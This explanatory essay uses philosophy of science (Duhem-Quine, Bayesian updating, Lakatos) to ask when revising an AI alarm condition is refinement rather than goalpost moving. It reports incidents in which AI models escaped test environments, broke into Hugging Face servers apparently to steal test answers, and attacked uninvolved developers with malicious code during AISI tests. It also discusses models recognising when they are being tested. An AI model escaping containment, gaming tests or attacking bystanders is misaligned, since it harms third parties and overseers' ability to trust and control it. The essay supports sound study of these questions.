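# Judging revised conditions for AI alarm before hindsight is available

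## What an alarm condition is and what it means to revise one

An alarm condition is an observable result, stated in advance, that its author says would justify alarm or a protective measure. For example, a town council might promise to evacuate the riverside when the water reaches a painted mark. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers, companies and outside critics state similar conditions about what AI systems might do, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon or breaking into other people's computers. They often change these conditions later, sometimes just when a result meets the condition or comes close to it. The change may correct a mistake in the original condition, but it may also let its author avoid an unwelcome conclusion, which people call "moving the goalposts". How well anyone can tell these apart when the change is made is a question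 for the philosophy of science and a practical question for anyone who relies on the warning.

### Why people state conditions in advance

Much recent thinking about AI is framed in terms of if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A follow-up paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines a "tripwire" as a capability dangerous enough to trigger strong and potentially costly safeguards.

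One reason for a developer to write down an alarm condition early is to bind itself. A developer that decides what a test result means only after seeing it, with a product launch waiting, has a strong incentive to decide that it means little. Publishing a condition beforehand removes some of that freedom, but not all of it. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also notes that a commitment can include an escape clause that lets the developer stop complying if a competitor outside the scheme is close to building something more capable.

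Conditions also make disagreement testable. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same if-then commitment, because signing it doesn't require either to concede anything about dates. The first expects the safeguards to come into force soon, while the second expects to pay for some testing and little else. When they sign, both believe they have agreed on what it would mean for a result to meet the condition, though they may later find that they had not.

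The remaining purpose is to get safeguards ready. Good security takes a long time to build, and with a stated condition, engineers know what to build toward and testers know what to test for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every company policy in its August 2024 review included capability thresholds and commitments to test for them and tighten security as models approached them.

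### The parts of a condition

An alarm condition has three parts: an observation, the danger its author thinks the observation indicates, and the response the condition calls for. The example used from here on is invented.

> Raise the alarm if an AI agent leaves its test environment and attacks outside systems.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as answering questions. A test environment is a closed-off set of machines where developers try out an agent. The observation here is that the agent gets out of the test environment and attacks someone else's computers. The response is to raise the alarm, which might mean halting a training run or informing a regulator.

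The sentence doesn't name the danger. This omission is common, and it causes trouble later because a reader can supply at least two dangers. The author may fear loss of control, in which agents pursue a goal past the limits their operators set. Or the author may fear offensive skill, the ability to break through well-defended systems no matter who gives the orders. An agent that escapes and attacks is some evidence of each, but how much depends on the circumstances. If the operators told it to attack, the episode may reveal a lot about its skill but less about whether it keeps to its limits.

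Even when an alarm condition spells out the danger, the observation it relies on is only a proxy for that danger. Nobody can run the ideal test of Karnofsky's weapons example, which would give determined novices an AI adviser and see whether they could make and release a real weapon. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, or question-and-answer tests that are strictly easier than the feared task. A model may wrongly look harmless on these tests because the testers prompted it badly, or wrongly look dangerous because it has memorised similar problems from its training data. Karnofsky expects that many current tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, so an author who never revised a condition would be ignoring what had been learned from testing.

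### Revision, refinement and goalpost moving

Suppose now that an agent does leave its test environment and attack outside systems, and that it does so in the course of a safety test. The author responds by changing the condition:

> Raise the alarm only if it does so outside a safety test.

A revision is a change to an alarm condition, or to what counts as meeting it, made after the condition was first stated. An author whose condition uses the word "attacked" could leave the wording alone and announce that an agent with its safeguards switched off had not "attacked" anybody in the relevant sense, which would have the same effect as changing the wording. An author can also revise by no longer addressing a risk. When OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that it would be troubling if companies gave particular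 risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

A revision is a refinement if it makes the condition a better sign of the danger it was meant to detect. It is goalpost moving if its main effect is to avoid the conclusion that the original condition called for. A verdict is a judgement that a revision, or a series of revisions, is one or the other. Some revisions are neither, since a change of wording may have no effect. A single revision can also both improve the condition as a sign and help its author avoid the conclusion, which is why goalpost moving is defined by the main effect.

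From outside, refining a condition can look like retreating from it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student who had always assumed, without saying so, that online friends would meet if one travelled near the other. The student noticed this assumption only when a seminar asked whether an AI companion could be a friend in the same sense. Adding it to the definition of friendship at that point sounds like an excuse to exclude AI, but it had been true of the student's friendships all along. The essay also defends the makers of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, who released harder versions after leading models' scores rose from around 5% to around 80% in about five years. It considers this legitimate because each version comes with a positive account of what the test measures and states beforehand what success would look like.

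People who warn of danger revise their conditions too. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines a cautious adviser who warns against an untested drug, then against going above 100 mg, then 250, then 500, as each dose turns out to be harmless. The person taking the drug concludes that the adviser is a fraud, takes 1000 mg and dies. The repeated revisions showed that the adviser could not say which dose was lethal, and a sceptic can fairly point that out, but they did not show that the adviser was wrong about there being a lethal dose.

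### Two readings of the same change

On the innocent reading of the invented example, the author had in mind an agent that breaks out and attacks when nobody wants it to attack anything. In a safety test of hacking ability, by contrast, the testers remove the usual restraints and ask for break-ins, and the agent breaks into the wrong place. The event exposes a gap in the original wording, and the author revises the wording to close it.

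On the self-serving reading, the author promised to raise the alarm and, when the moment came, found a reason not to. The original wording partly supports this reading. An agent can leave a test environment only if somebody has put it in one, so the condition was about tests from the start, and the exception removes much of what it covered. The author can reply that developers test agents for many purposes, including ordinary product trials, and that the exception applies only to tests that invite dangerous behaviour. Readers of the revised sentence can't yet know whether the author will keep "safety test" that narrow.

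The timing of a revision also doesn't show whether it is evasive or honest, though accusers rely heavily on it. An evasive author revises the condition right after the embarrassing event, but an honest one does too, because that is when the flaw comes to light.

In July 2026 something close to the invented case happened. OpenAI disclosed that, during a test with reduced safeguards, its models had escaped an environment that was supposed to be highly isolated and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported both reactions. Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction risk from AI, called the event a warning shot, while others found it unsurprising because people at OpenAI had chosen to turn some safeguards off.

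Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* argues for the innocent reading. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking scenarios, and went after the Hugging Face server that stored the solutions. Newport argues that such test systems exist to get around network restrictions and break into servers. He blames OpenAI for carelessly letting unpredictable software run without proper limits. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects arguments of this kind as invitations to stop thinking about AI. It says that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had attacked a partner company, and that the company did not notice for several days.

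The details of the test give some support to each side. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that ExploitGym's instructions called for solutions by the intended method, so the models were not simply following instructions. But the instructions did not specify which method was intended, and stealing the answers may have been the surest way to get a good score. This weakens the simplest innocent explanation, that the models were told to hack, but not the better one, that a badly built test rewarded the wrong thing. Even the better explanation may not justify less alarm, since developers may train agents on tasks with the same flaw.

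Philosophers call part of this difficulty the Duhem-Quine thesis. It holds that hypotheses can be tested only in groups, so a failed prediction does not show which member of the group is false. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of revisions by whether it leads to new predictions that come true, though finding out takes time.

### Soundness, sincerity and what to do meanwhile

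People arguing about a revision usually mix together three questions that need different evidence: whether the revision is sound, whether its author is sincere, and what people should do until they know.

The soundness of a new condition depends on how well it tracks the danger, not on its author's state of mind. In the invented example, this depends on whether agents that break out during safety tests also tend to break out elsewhere. If they do, the exception discards a good early sign, but if breakouts in tests come almost entirely from how the tests are set up, it removes false alarms.

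Sincerity concerns that state of mind, and the evidence for it includes private messages and how the author treated similar results when nothing was at stake. It doesn't determine whether the revision is sound. A company might adopt the safety-test exception purely to avoid a costly pause and still improve its condition, while a researcher with nothing to gain might adopt it in good faith and be wrong. Interests are also a weak guide here, because nearly everyone has some, and rejecting every argument from an interested party would leave very few. One computer scientist told ABC News that alarming disclosures help OpenAI raise money, and Astral Codex Ten observes that Hugging Face had its own reasons to present the break-in as an argument for openly available models. The Platformer columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

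People can decide what to do before they have a verdict, by weighing the harm that each possible mistake would do. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine the conditions they might have written in 2020, such as AI systems showing what looks like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have now met or nearly met them. It adds that whether they truly did "doesn't particularly matter", because developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous and not wait until it definitely is. One weakness of the exercise is that anyone who writes a 2020 condition afterwards already knows the results, so the condition was never at risk of going unmet. "Potentially dangerous" is also a very easy standard to meet, given Karnofsky's remark that it will probably never be possible to rule out dangerous capabilities completely. Even so, people can separate the decision to act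 from the verdict. A developer can stop a training run for two weeks without deciding whether the safety-test exception is a refinement. OpenAI paused some training for about that long and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Evidence that comes after the revision

When someone revises an alarm condition, most of the evidence that would show whether the revision is sound does not exist yet. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* illustrates this with a sequence of real cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate about 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Observers could discount this because humans still steered the attacks and the public barely felt the damage. By April 2026 Anthropic was describing a model that had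 broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. In July a security firm documented what it took to be the first ransomware attacker automated from end to end. Meanwhile, attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, about three-quarters automated, had exposed hundreds of millions of records. Within about eight months, observers could no longer rely on either reason. This does not show that they were unreasonable to do so in November, when humans really were steering those attacks.

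Drawing conclusions too quickly also has risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, many people said it proved that current alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, do not work. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied, in a comment reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI might not have applied such training to some of the models involved. He worried that people who share his concern about AI would overclaim and then look foolish when more evidence came out.

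A warning, however, is useful only before the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious damage. Every revised condition raises a small version of this dilemma. Waiting another year would nearly always allow a better-founded verdict, and the same will be true next year, as Astral Codex Ten says of proposals to postpone a slowdown in AI development. Anyone who keeps putting off the verdict for this reason will eventually have waited too long.

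Waiting for a sign that nobody could explain away doesn't help much either. The essayist Gwern notes that people who dismiss near misses often promise to take a danger seriously once there is a "real warning shot", but usually don't say what that would be. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* quotes a researcher who did name one when asked: "An AI takes control of a data center." The post says this would probably be too late.

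## Why logic lets any single revision be defended

Authors who revise an alarm condition after an unwelcome result usually blame how the result came about, for example by objecting that the test was unrealistic, the instructions were careless or the logs are misleading. Critics tend to see these objections as excuses, and sometimes they are right, but deductive logic alone never rules the objections out. The Duhem-Quine thesis explains why. Several philosophers have replied that people can rely on more than deductive logic, and some of their proposals can be used on the day of the revision.

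### From a failed prediction to a choice of culprits

Call the hypothesis under test H. H alone rarely implies anything observable. To get a prediction from it, people also need auxiliary assumptions, which are background claims such as "the instrument works" or "the test was realistic". Call these assumptions together A, and the predicted observation O. The argument has three steps.

1. If H and A are both true, O will happen.
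2. O does not happen.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that H is false. That conclusion needs the further premise that A is true, and the failed prediction gives no reason to believe that premise.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists rely on theory even to read their instruments, so every experiment tests a whole group of propositions. When the prediction fails, they learn that at least one proposition in the group is false, but not which one (Duhem, quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). A physicist who blames one proposition is implicitly trusting all the others. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is diseased from the state of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker,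 who can take the watch apart.

Duhem thought physicists settle such cases by "good sense", a judgement that goes beyond logic. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light is a stream of particles. Together with its auxiliary assumptions, that theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and in 1850 Léon Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Biot could have kept the theory and changed one of those assumptions without contradicting himself. He gave it up instead, and Duhem thought that holding out much longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem offered no procedure for recognising good sense while two competent physicists still disagree. He expected one side's case to become so clear in time that the other would give up, but a warning is needed before then.

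The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, such as pleading hallucination or even amending the laws of logic. Duhem's claim covered physics and the group of hypotheses behind a particular experiment, while Quine's covered all of a person's beliefs, including mathematics. Quine's claim is also stronger. Duhem held that a failed prediction leaves open where the error lies, but Quine held that there is always some way to keep whichever statement a person wants to keep. Duhem's claim is hard to deny, and it is enough to cause trouble for alarm conditions. Only Quine's would guarantee every reviser a defence, and it has met much more resistance.

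### What the reviser of the invented example can blame

In the invented example, an AI agent left its test environment and attacked outside systems during a safety test. Let H be the reassuring hypothesis that this agent keeps to the limits its operators set, and let O be the prediction that it stays inside the test environment. To get from H to O, the author has to assume at least four other things.

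| Auxiliary assumption | How a reviser blames it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The test was realistic | The agent breaks out only in safety tests | The same agent's behaviour in ordinary use |
| The prompting was sound | The instructions or the scoring rewarded a break-in | New runs with better instructions and scoring |
| The measurement was correct | The logs are wrong, or the "outside" system was part of the test | An independent reading of the logs |
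| The behaviour indicates the danger | Leaving this environment is no sign of an agent that ignores its limits | Whether agents that break out also ignore limits elsewhere |

H and these four assumptions can be true or false in 32 combinations. The break-out rules out only the combination in which all five are true. H is still true in 15 of the remaining 31. The count doesn't measure how probable each combination is, but it shows that a single failed prediction rules out very little by deduction.

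The author's revision, to raise the alarm only if the agent attacks outside a safety test, assumes that safety tests are unrealistic. But if safety tests reveal little about ordinary use, the author can no longer cite the earlier tests in which agents didn't break out. The author can keep that evidence by narrowing the objection to say that a test that tempts an agent to break out may exaggerate bad behaviour but doesn't hide any, so an agent that resists the temptation is still reassuring. This defence is better but riskier for the author, because it implies that agents will break out less often once the testers remove the temptation, which can be tested.

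People who are already alarmed have the same freedom. If an agent behaves well in a test, they can suppose that it behaved well only because it recognised the test, and deduction can't rule that out either.

### Trivial rescues and reasonable ones

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, argued in *The Duhemian Argument* (1960) that giving up A removes the contradiction but leaves the observation unexplained. To rescue H fully, a defender needs a new set of assumptions, A′, that together with H implies what people saw. He accepted that such a set always exists if anything may go into it. The defender can put the observation itself into A′, or change what the words mean. In Grünbaum's example, someone could maintain that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. He called such rescues trivial and argued that nobody had shown that a non-trivial one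 exists for every hypothesis and every observation. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

Grünbaum also tried to show that observation could refute a single hypothesis in isolation, using an example from the geometry of physical space. This was a weaker objection to Duhem than his distinction was to Quine, because the refutation was only as secure as the separate evidence that nothing was distorting the measuring rods.

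The distinction applies fairly directly to alarm conditions. An author does what the buttermilk theorist does by announcing that an agent with its safeguards off did not "attack" anyone in the relevant sense, or by letting "safety test" expand to cover any place where an agent misbehaves. By contrast, the claim that the scoring rewarded agents for stealing the answers is a non-trivial rescue, because it implies that agents will mostly stay inside after someone repairs the scoring. Readers can usually tell on the day of a revision whether the author has made a claim with such consequences, though they may have to wait to learn whether it is true.

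In 1965 Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, defended Duhem against Grünbaum. He argued that Duhem needed to show only that nobody can be certain that no rescue exists, not that one exists in every case. But in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), Laudan criticized people who had drawn large conclusions from the thesis. Quine's claim that people "can" hold any statement true might mean that they can do so without contradiction, which is correct but modest. It might also mean that they can do so reasonably, but Quine had given no argument for that. Reasonable people use rules of evidence that go well beyond consistency, such as giving more credit to a hypothesis that has survived tests it could have failed.

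Laudan's point rules out one common defence of revisions, that nobody can prove the test was sound. This is true, but anyone revising a test could say it, including people who are plainly moving the goalposts, so it doesn't support any particular revision. The author has to give some reason to think that this test was at fault on this occasion. Laudan did not supply a way to measure how good such a reason is.

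### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them with Bayes's theorem when evidence comes in. On their account, a failed prediction can lower the probability of H a little and that of A a lot, or the reverse, and they can calculate which. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, restates the best-known example, which he first published in 1979.

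The moon appeared to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the observed acceleration from Newton's theory, and scientists celebrated a triumph. Then the English astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. After he corrected it, the theory no longer gave the right figure, so the observation that had supported Newton's theory now counted against it. Astronomers were not much troubled and blamed the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

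Dorling asked whether this was dogmatism. Let H be the relevant part of Newton's theory and A the assumption about the earth's rotation. He supposed that a scientist of the time would have given H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, independently of each other. He then estimated how likely the observed motion would be under each combination. H and A together implied a different figure, so that combination gets 0. If A was false, some disturbance could account for the motion whether Newton was right or wrong, and Dorling set both of those cases at 1, since only the ratios affect the answer. If Newton was wrong and A was true, he put the value at 1/50, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory had just as much difficulty with the moon.

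| Combination | Probability before | Expectation of the observed motion | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the sum of the products, 0.4012. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to about 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, also gives Dorling's figures for the earlier episode, when Laplace's result seemed to confirm everything. The probability of the theory rose to 0.996 and that of the auxiliary to 0.964. On these numbers, the astronomers were justified in treating the success as important and the failure as minor.

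The auxiliary takes most of the blame even when it starts with a higher probability than Newton's theory. Dorling exchanged the two starting values, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, and the theory fell only to 0.56 while the auxiliary fell to 0.067. The 1/50 figure matters most. If Newton's rivals had all predicted the motion, the 1/50 would become 1, and with the original starting values the theory would fall to 0.78 and the auxiliary to 0.13.

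Michael Strevens reached the same result by a more general route in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He separated out the part of the evidence's effect that comes purely from learning that H and A are not both true. When H and A are independent, that part is:

> new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

With 0.9 and 0.6 this again gives 0.78. The formula also shows, as Dorling's example does not, that H loses more probability the better established A was beforehand. If A had started at 0.95, H would drop from 0.9 to 0.31. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, a developer that never checked the environment can therefore blame it much more easily than one that checked it thoroughly and told everyone so. This is an unattractive feature of the arithmetic and a good reason to insist on the checks.

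Dorling set limits on when a theory can be shielded from an awkward result. *The Duhem Problem* quotes his 1979 conditions: the theory must be substantially more probable than one half, and no plausible rival may readily explain the result. He thought these conditions often hold in physics but seldom in the social sciences. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as rival theories had led people to expect, so Marx's followers could not save much of his theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

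Most disputes about AI alarms resemble the case of Marx more than the case of the moon. The obvious rival to the hypothesis that an agent keeps to its limits is that it doesn't, and people who hold that view have been predicting break-outs for years. An author who protects the reassuring hypothesis by blaming the test therefore lacks the advantage Newton's defenders had. The author may still be right, if there is good independent evidence that the test was bad.

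The philosopher Deborah Mayo doubts that this solves Duhem's problem. She calls the lunar calculation a homework assignment to find probabilities that produce the verdict scientists reached. Someone who swapped all the values Dorling gave the theory and the auxiliary would blame Newton's theory with equal rigour. (Swapping only the starting probabilities is not enough, as Dorling's own check shows. The expectations must be swapped too.) Deciding where the error lies then requires deciding whose probabilities are right.

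A second historical case supports her. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine was measured at 35.83 instead of the 36 his hypothesis predicted, and Prout blamed the measurements. The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended him by assigning initial probabilities of 0.9 to the hypothesis and 0.6 to the accuracy of the measurements. The chlorine result lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. But *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent had been sceptical of Prout all along, so the 0.9 reflects only his admirers' confidence.

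Mayo instead asks which claims have been through a demanding test. She distinguishes two situations that revisers often confuse. In the first, there are positive grounds for thinking that the auxiliary is false and caused the anomaly. In the second, nobody has adequately ruled out an error in the auxiliary. Adams's correction alone put astronomers in the second situation, and she thinks Dorling was wrong to treat them, with his figure of 0.003, as being in the first. The second situation justifies withholding judgement about H, but it doesn't justify announcing that the test was to blame, and it only weakly supports a permanent change to an alarm condition. Moving from the second situation to the first requires testing the claim that the auxiliary is at fault.

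### A test of the excuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, did this in 2026 after an incident of its own. In July, during tests of hacking skill, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the tests. AISI's incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counted 19 instances in 122 attempts. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) singles out Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which tried to compromise an uninvolved developer's software project. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the instances, in 43 runs, to Mythos 5.

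Anyone who wanted to explain the episode away could point to three things. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to refrain from manipulating people, because they had not realised that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Finally, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it may have thought it was attacking part of the exercise.

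That last explanation is the most comforting, and similar mistakes do happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems. The operators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In those cases, the auxiliary assumption that the model had correct information about its situation was false.

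The artefact reading of AISI's incident is that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the test, and would not have attacked someone it had been told was real. This is a non-trivial rescue in Grünbaum's sense because it implies that attacks should become rarer when the model receives better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that implication in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers took the summary from shortly before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing could reach the outside world. They ran it 25 times at each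 of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers questioned it directly, separately from the task, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. So the information had registered at least well enough to affect its answers, but it made no difference to whether the model attacked.

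Some invented numbers show how far this should move an observer. Suppose that before the replay the observer gives the artefact reading a probability of 0.6. If that reading is correct, an unchanged attack rate would be surprising, so give it a probability of 0.2. If the reading is wrong, an unchanged rate is what one would expect, say with a probability of 0.8. Then:

> 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

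The probability of the artefact reading has fallen from above one half to roughly one in four. The replay used scenarios and models that AISI already had, and AISI published it in October, about three months after the incident. It made this comforting explanation less credible without anyone having to wait for a catastrophe or for the long-run results of a scientific programme.

### Disputed numbers and further assumptions

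People who disagree about AI will also disagree about the 0.6. An observer who started at 0.9 would finish at 0.69 and could reasonably go on believing the artefact reading. One who started at 0.3 would finish just below 0.1. As long as they both accepted the 0.2 and the 0.8, they would agree on the direction of the shift and the factor by which the odds had shifted.

Revisers may not accept these probabilities. The replay was itself a simulation, and if Mythos 5 recognised that, the clarifications could have had little effect. Duhem's point applies again, because testing an auxiliary assumption relies on further auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the 0.2 is right for a model that took the replay at face value, but an unchanged rate has a probability of 0.9 for a model that recognised it as fake. A reviser who gives even odds that Mythos 5 recognised the replay would then assign the artefact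 reading a probability of about 0.51, which reverses most of the drop.

But the reviser can't freely assume even odds that the model recognised the replay, because there is some evidence about this. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models wrote in their reasoning that their results were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did so in 89% of runs, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay because it was so aware of being in a simulation. For Mythos 5 the figure was under 10%. If the chance that it recognised the replay was 0.1, the artefact reading has a probability of about 0.34, not far above the original 0.27. A model may notice things that it doesn't write down, so the 10% is a rough guide. Still, the reviser's fuller story, that the attack was an artefact and the model also recognised the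 replay, starts with a probability of only 0.06 (0.6 times 0.1). Two claims together can never be more probable than the less probable of them, so each further assumption lowers the probability of the whole story unless it brings its own evidence.

Even a correct artefact reading may be less reassuring than it seems, because models may also mistake the real world for a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that none of it is real.

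A reviser could also drop the artefact reading and point to the missing instructions instead. This explanation has better evidence. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction would normally appear in the operators' own directions to the model, where it might have worked even better. The lack of a clear prohibition therefore mattered, and an author who says so has positive grounds in Mayo's sense. Those grounds support quite well the claim that the model usually obeys an explicit prohibition, but the results contradict the claim that it does not attack bystanders even when nobody has forbidden it. The second claim is closer to what AISI's testers had assumed when they left the instruction out. An author who moves from the second claim to the first without saying so has changed the meaning of "keeps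 to its limits", which is a less obvious form of Grünbaum's trivial rescue.

The results for newer models raise the same difficulty for people who remain alarmed. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. That is a fair report of the evidence, and it leaves the alarmed observer in the second of Mayo's two situations, where no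 one has established whether the auxiliary is at fault. If the same observer discounted every good result in this way, without ever naming a test that the model could pass, the objection would be to the whole sequence of excuses, which is what Lakatos proposed to judge.

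## Lakatos's test and how long its verdicts took

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, accepted that people can always rescue a theory from a single awkward result by adjusting something else. He therefore judged the series of adjustments made over the years by whether they led to discoveries or only explained away failures. He set out the idea in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) and expanded it in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave. One part of his test can be applied on the day a theory is revised, but the other parts take longer, sometimes about a century in his own examples.

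### The core, the belt and the plan

Lakatos judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a core of claims the programme's supporters have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, the core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The theories differ in their auxiliary assumptions, which Lakatos called a "protective belt" around the core. For Newtonians, these included the number of planets, their masses and the way telescopes work. When a prediction failed, Newtonians changed the belt and left the core alone. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the changes kept leading to new discoveries.

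A good programme also has a plan for changing the belt, which Lakatos called its "positive heuristic". Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. He knew this was false, since his own third law implies that the planet also pulls on the sun. He then let both move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and later allowed for spin and the planets' pull on one another. He made hardly any of these changes because a prediction had failed. He foresaw most of them when he drew up the first model, and Lakatos took this foresight as the mark of a programme that is more than a series of ad hoc fixes.

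In the invented example, the author's core might be that agents trained by this developer's method stay within the limits their operators set. The belt includes the assumption that safety tests show how agents behave elsewhere. By making an exception for safety tests, the author gives up this assumption to save the core. The core of the critics' programme might be that such agents ignore their limits whenever that helps them finish a task, and its belt must explain why they usually behave well.

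### Two kinds of progress

Consider a series of theories T1, T2, T3 and so on. Each comes from the one before when somebody adds an auxiliary assumption, or reinterprets a term, to deal with an awkward result. Each must also keep whatever in its predecessor nobody has refuted. In the 1970 essay, Lakatos defined progress for such a series in two steps:

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory has more empirical content than the last, which means that it predicts some new and unexpected fact.
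- It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of this extra content.

A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other series is degenerating.

To count as unexpected, a new fact must be improbable, or even impossible, given what people believed before. Someone who knows that one swan is white makes no progress by predicting that the next will be white too. Einstein's theory met this standard by implying that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. A developer who has watched an agent behave well through a thousand routine jobs would not meet the standard by predicting good behaviour in the next one.

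Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, and he had worked for the communist takeover of Hungary before fleeing the country in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that he granted that early Marxists had made bold predictions, for instance that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country and that socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained everything that went wrong, including the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, but always after the fact.

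### Why success need only be occasional

In his lectures, Lakatos used an invented story about an astronomer who never gives up Newton's theory, even when a planet strays slightly from the path the theory implies. The astronomer suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling the first one off course, works out where it must be and asks for a bigger telescope. When the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer questions the theory behind its instruments.

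Lakatos thought this respectable, though it looks like a parody of excuse-making, because each excuse gives people a place to look for something nobody has seen. If one of the searches succeeds, Newton's theory has led to a discovery. He therefore asked for new content at every step but for confirmation only "intermittently". He called the story an outstanding success for science, but it is one only if some of the searches eventually succeed. Until the first success, an astronomer whose searches will all fail behaves in exactly the same way as one who will eventually find something.

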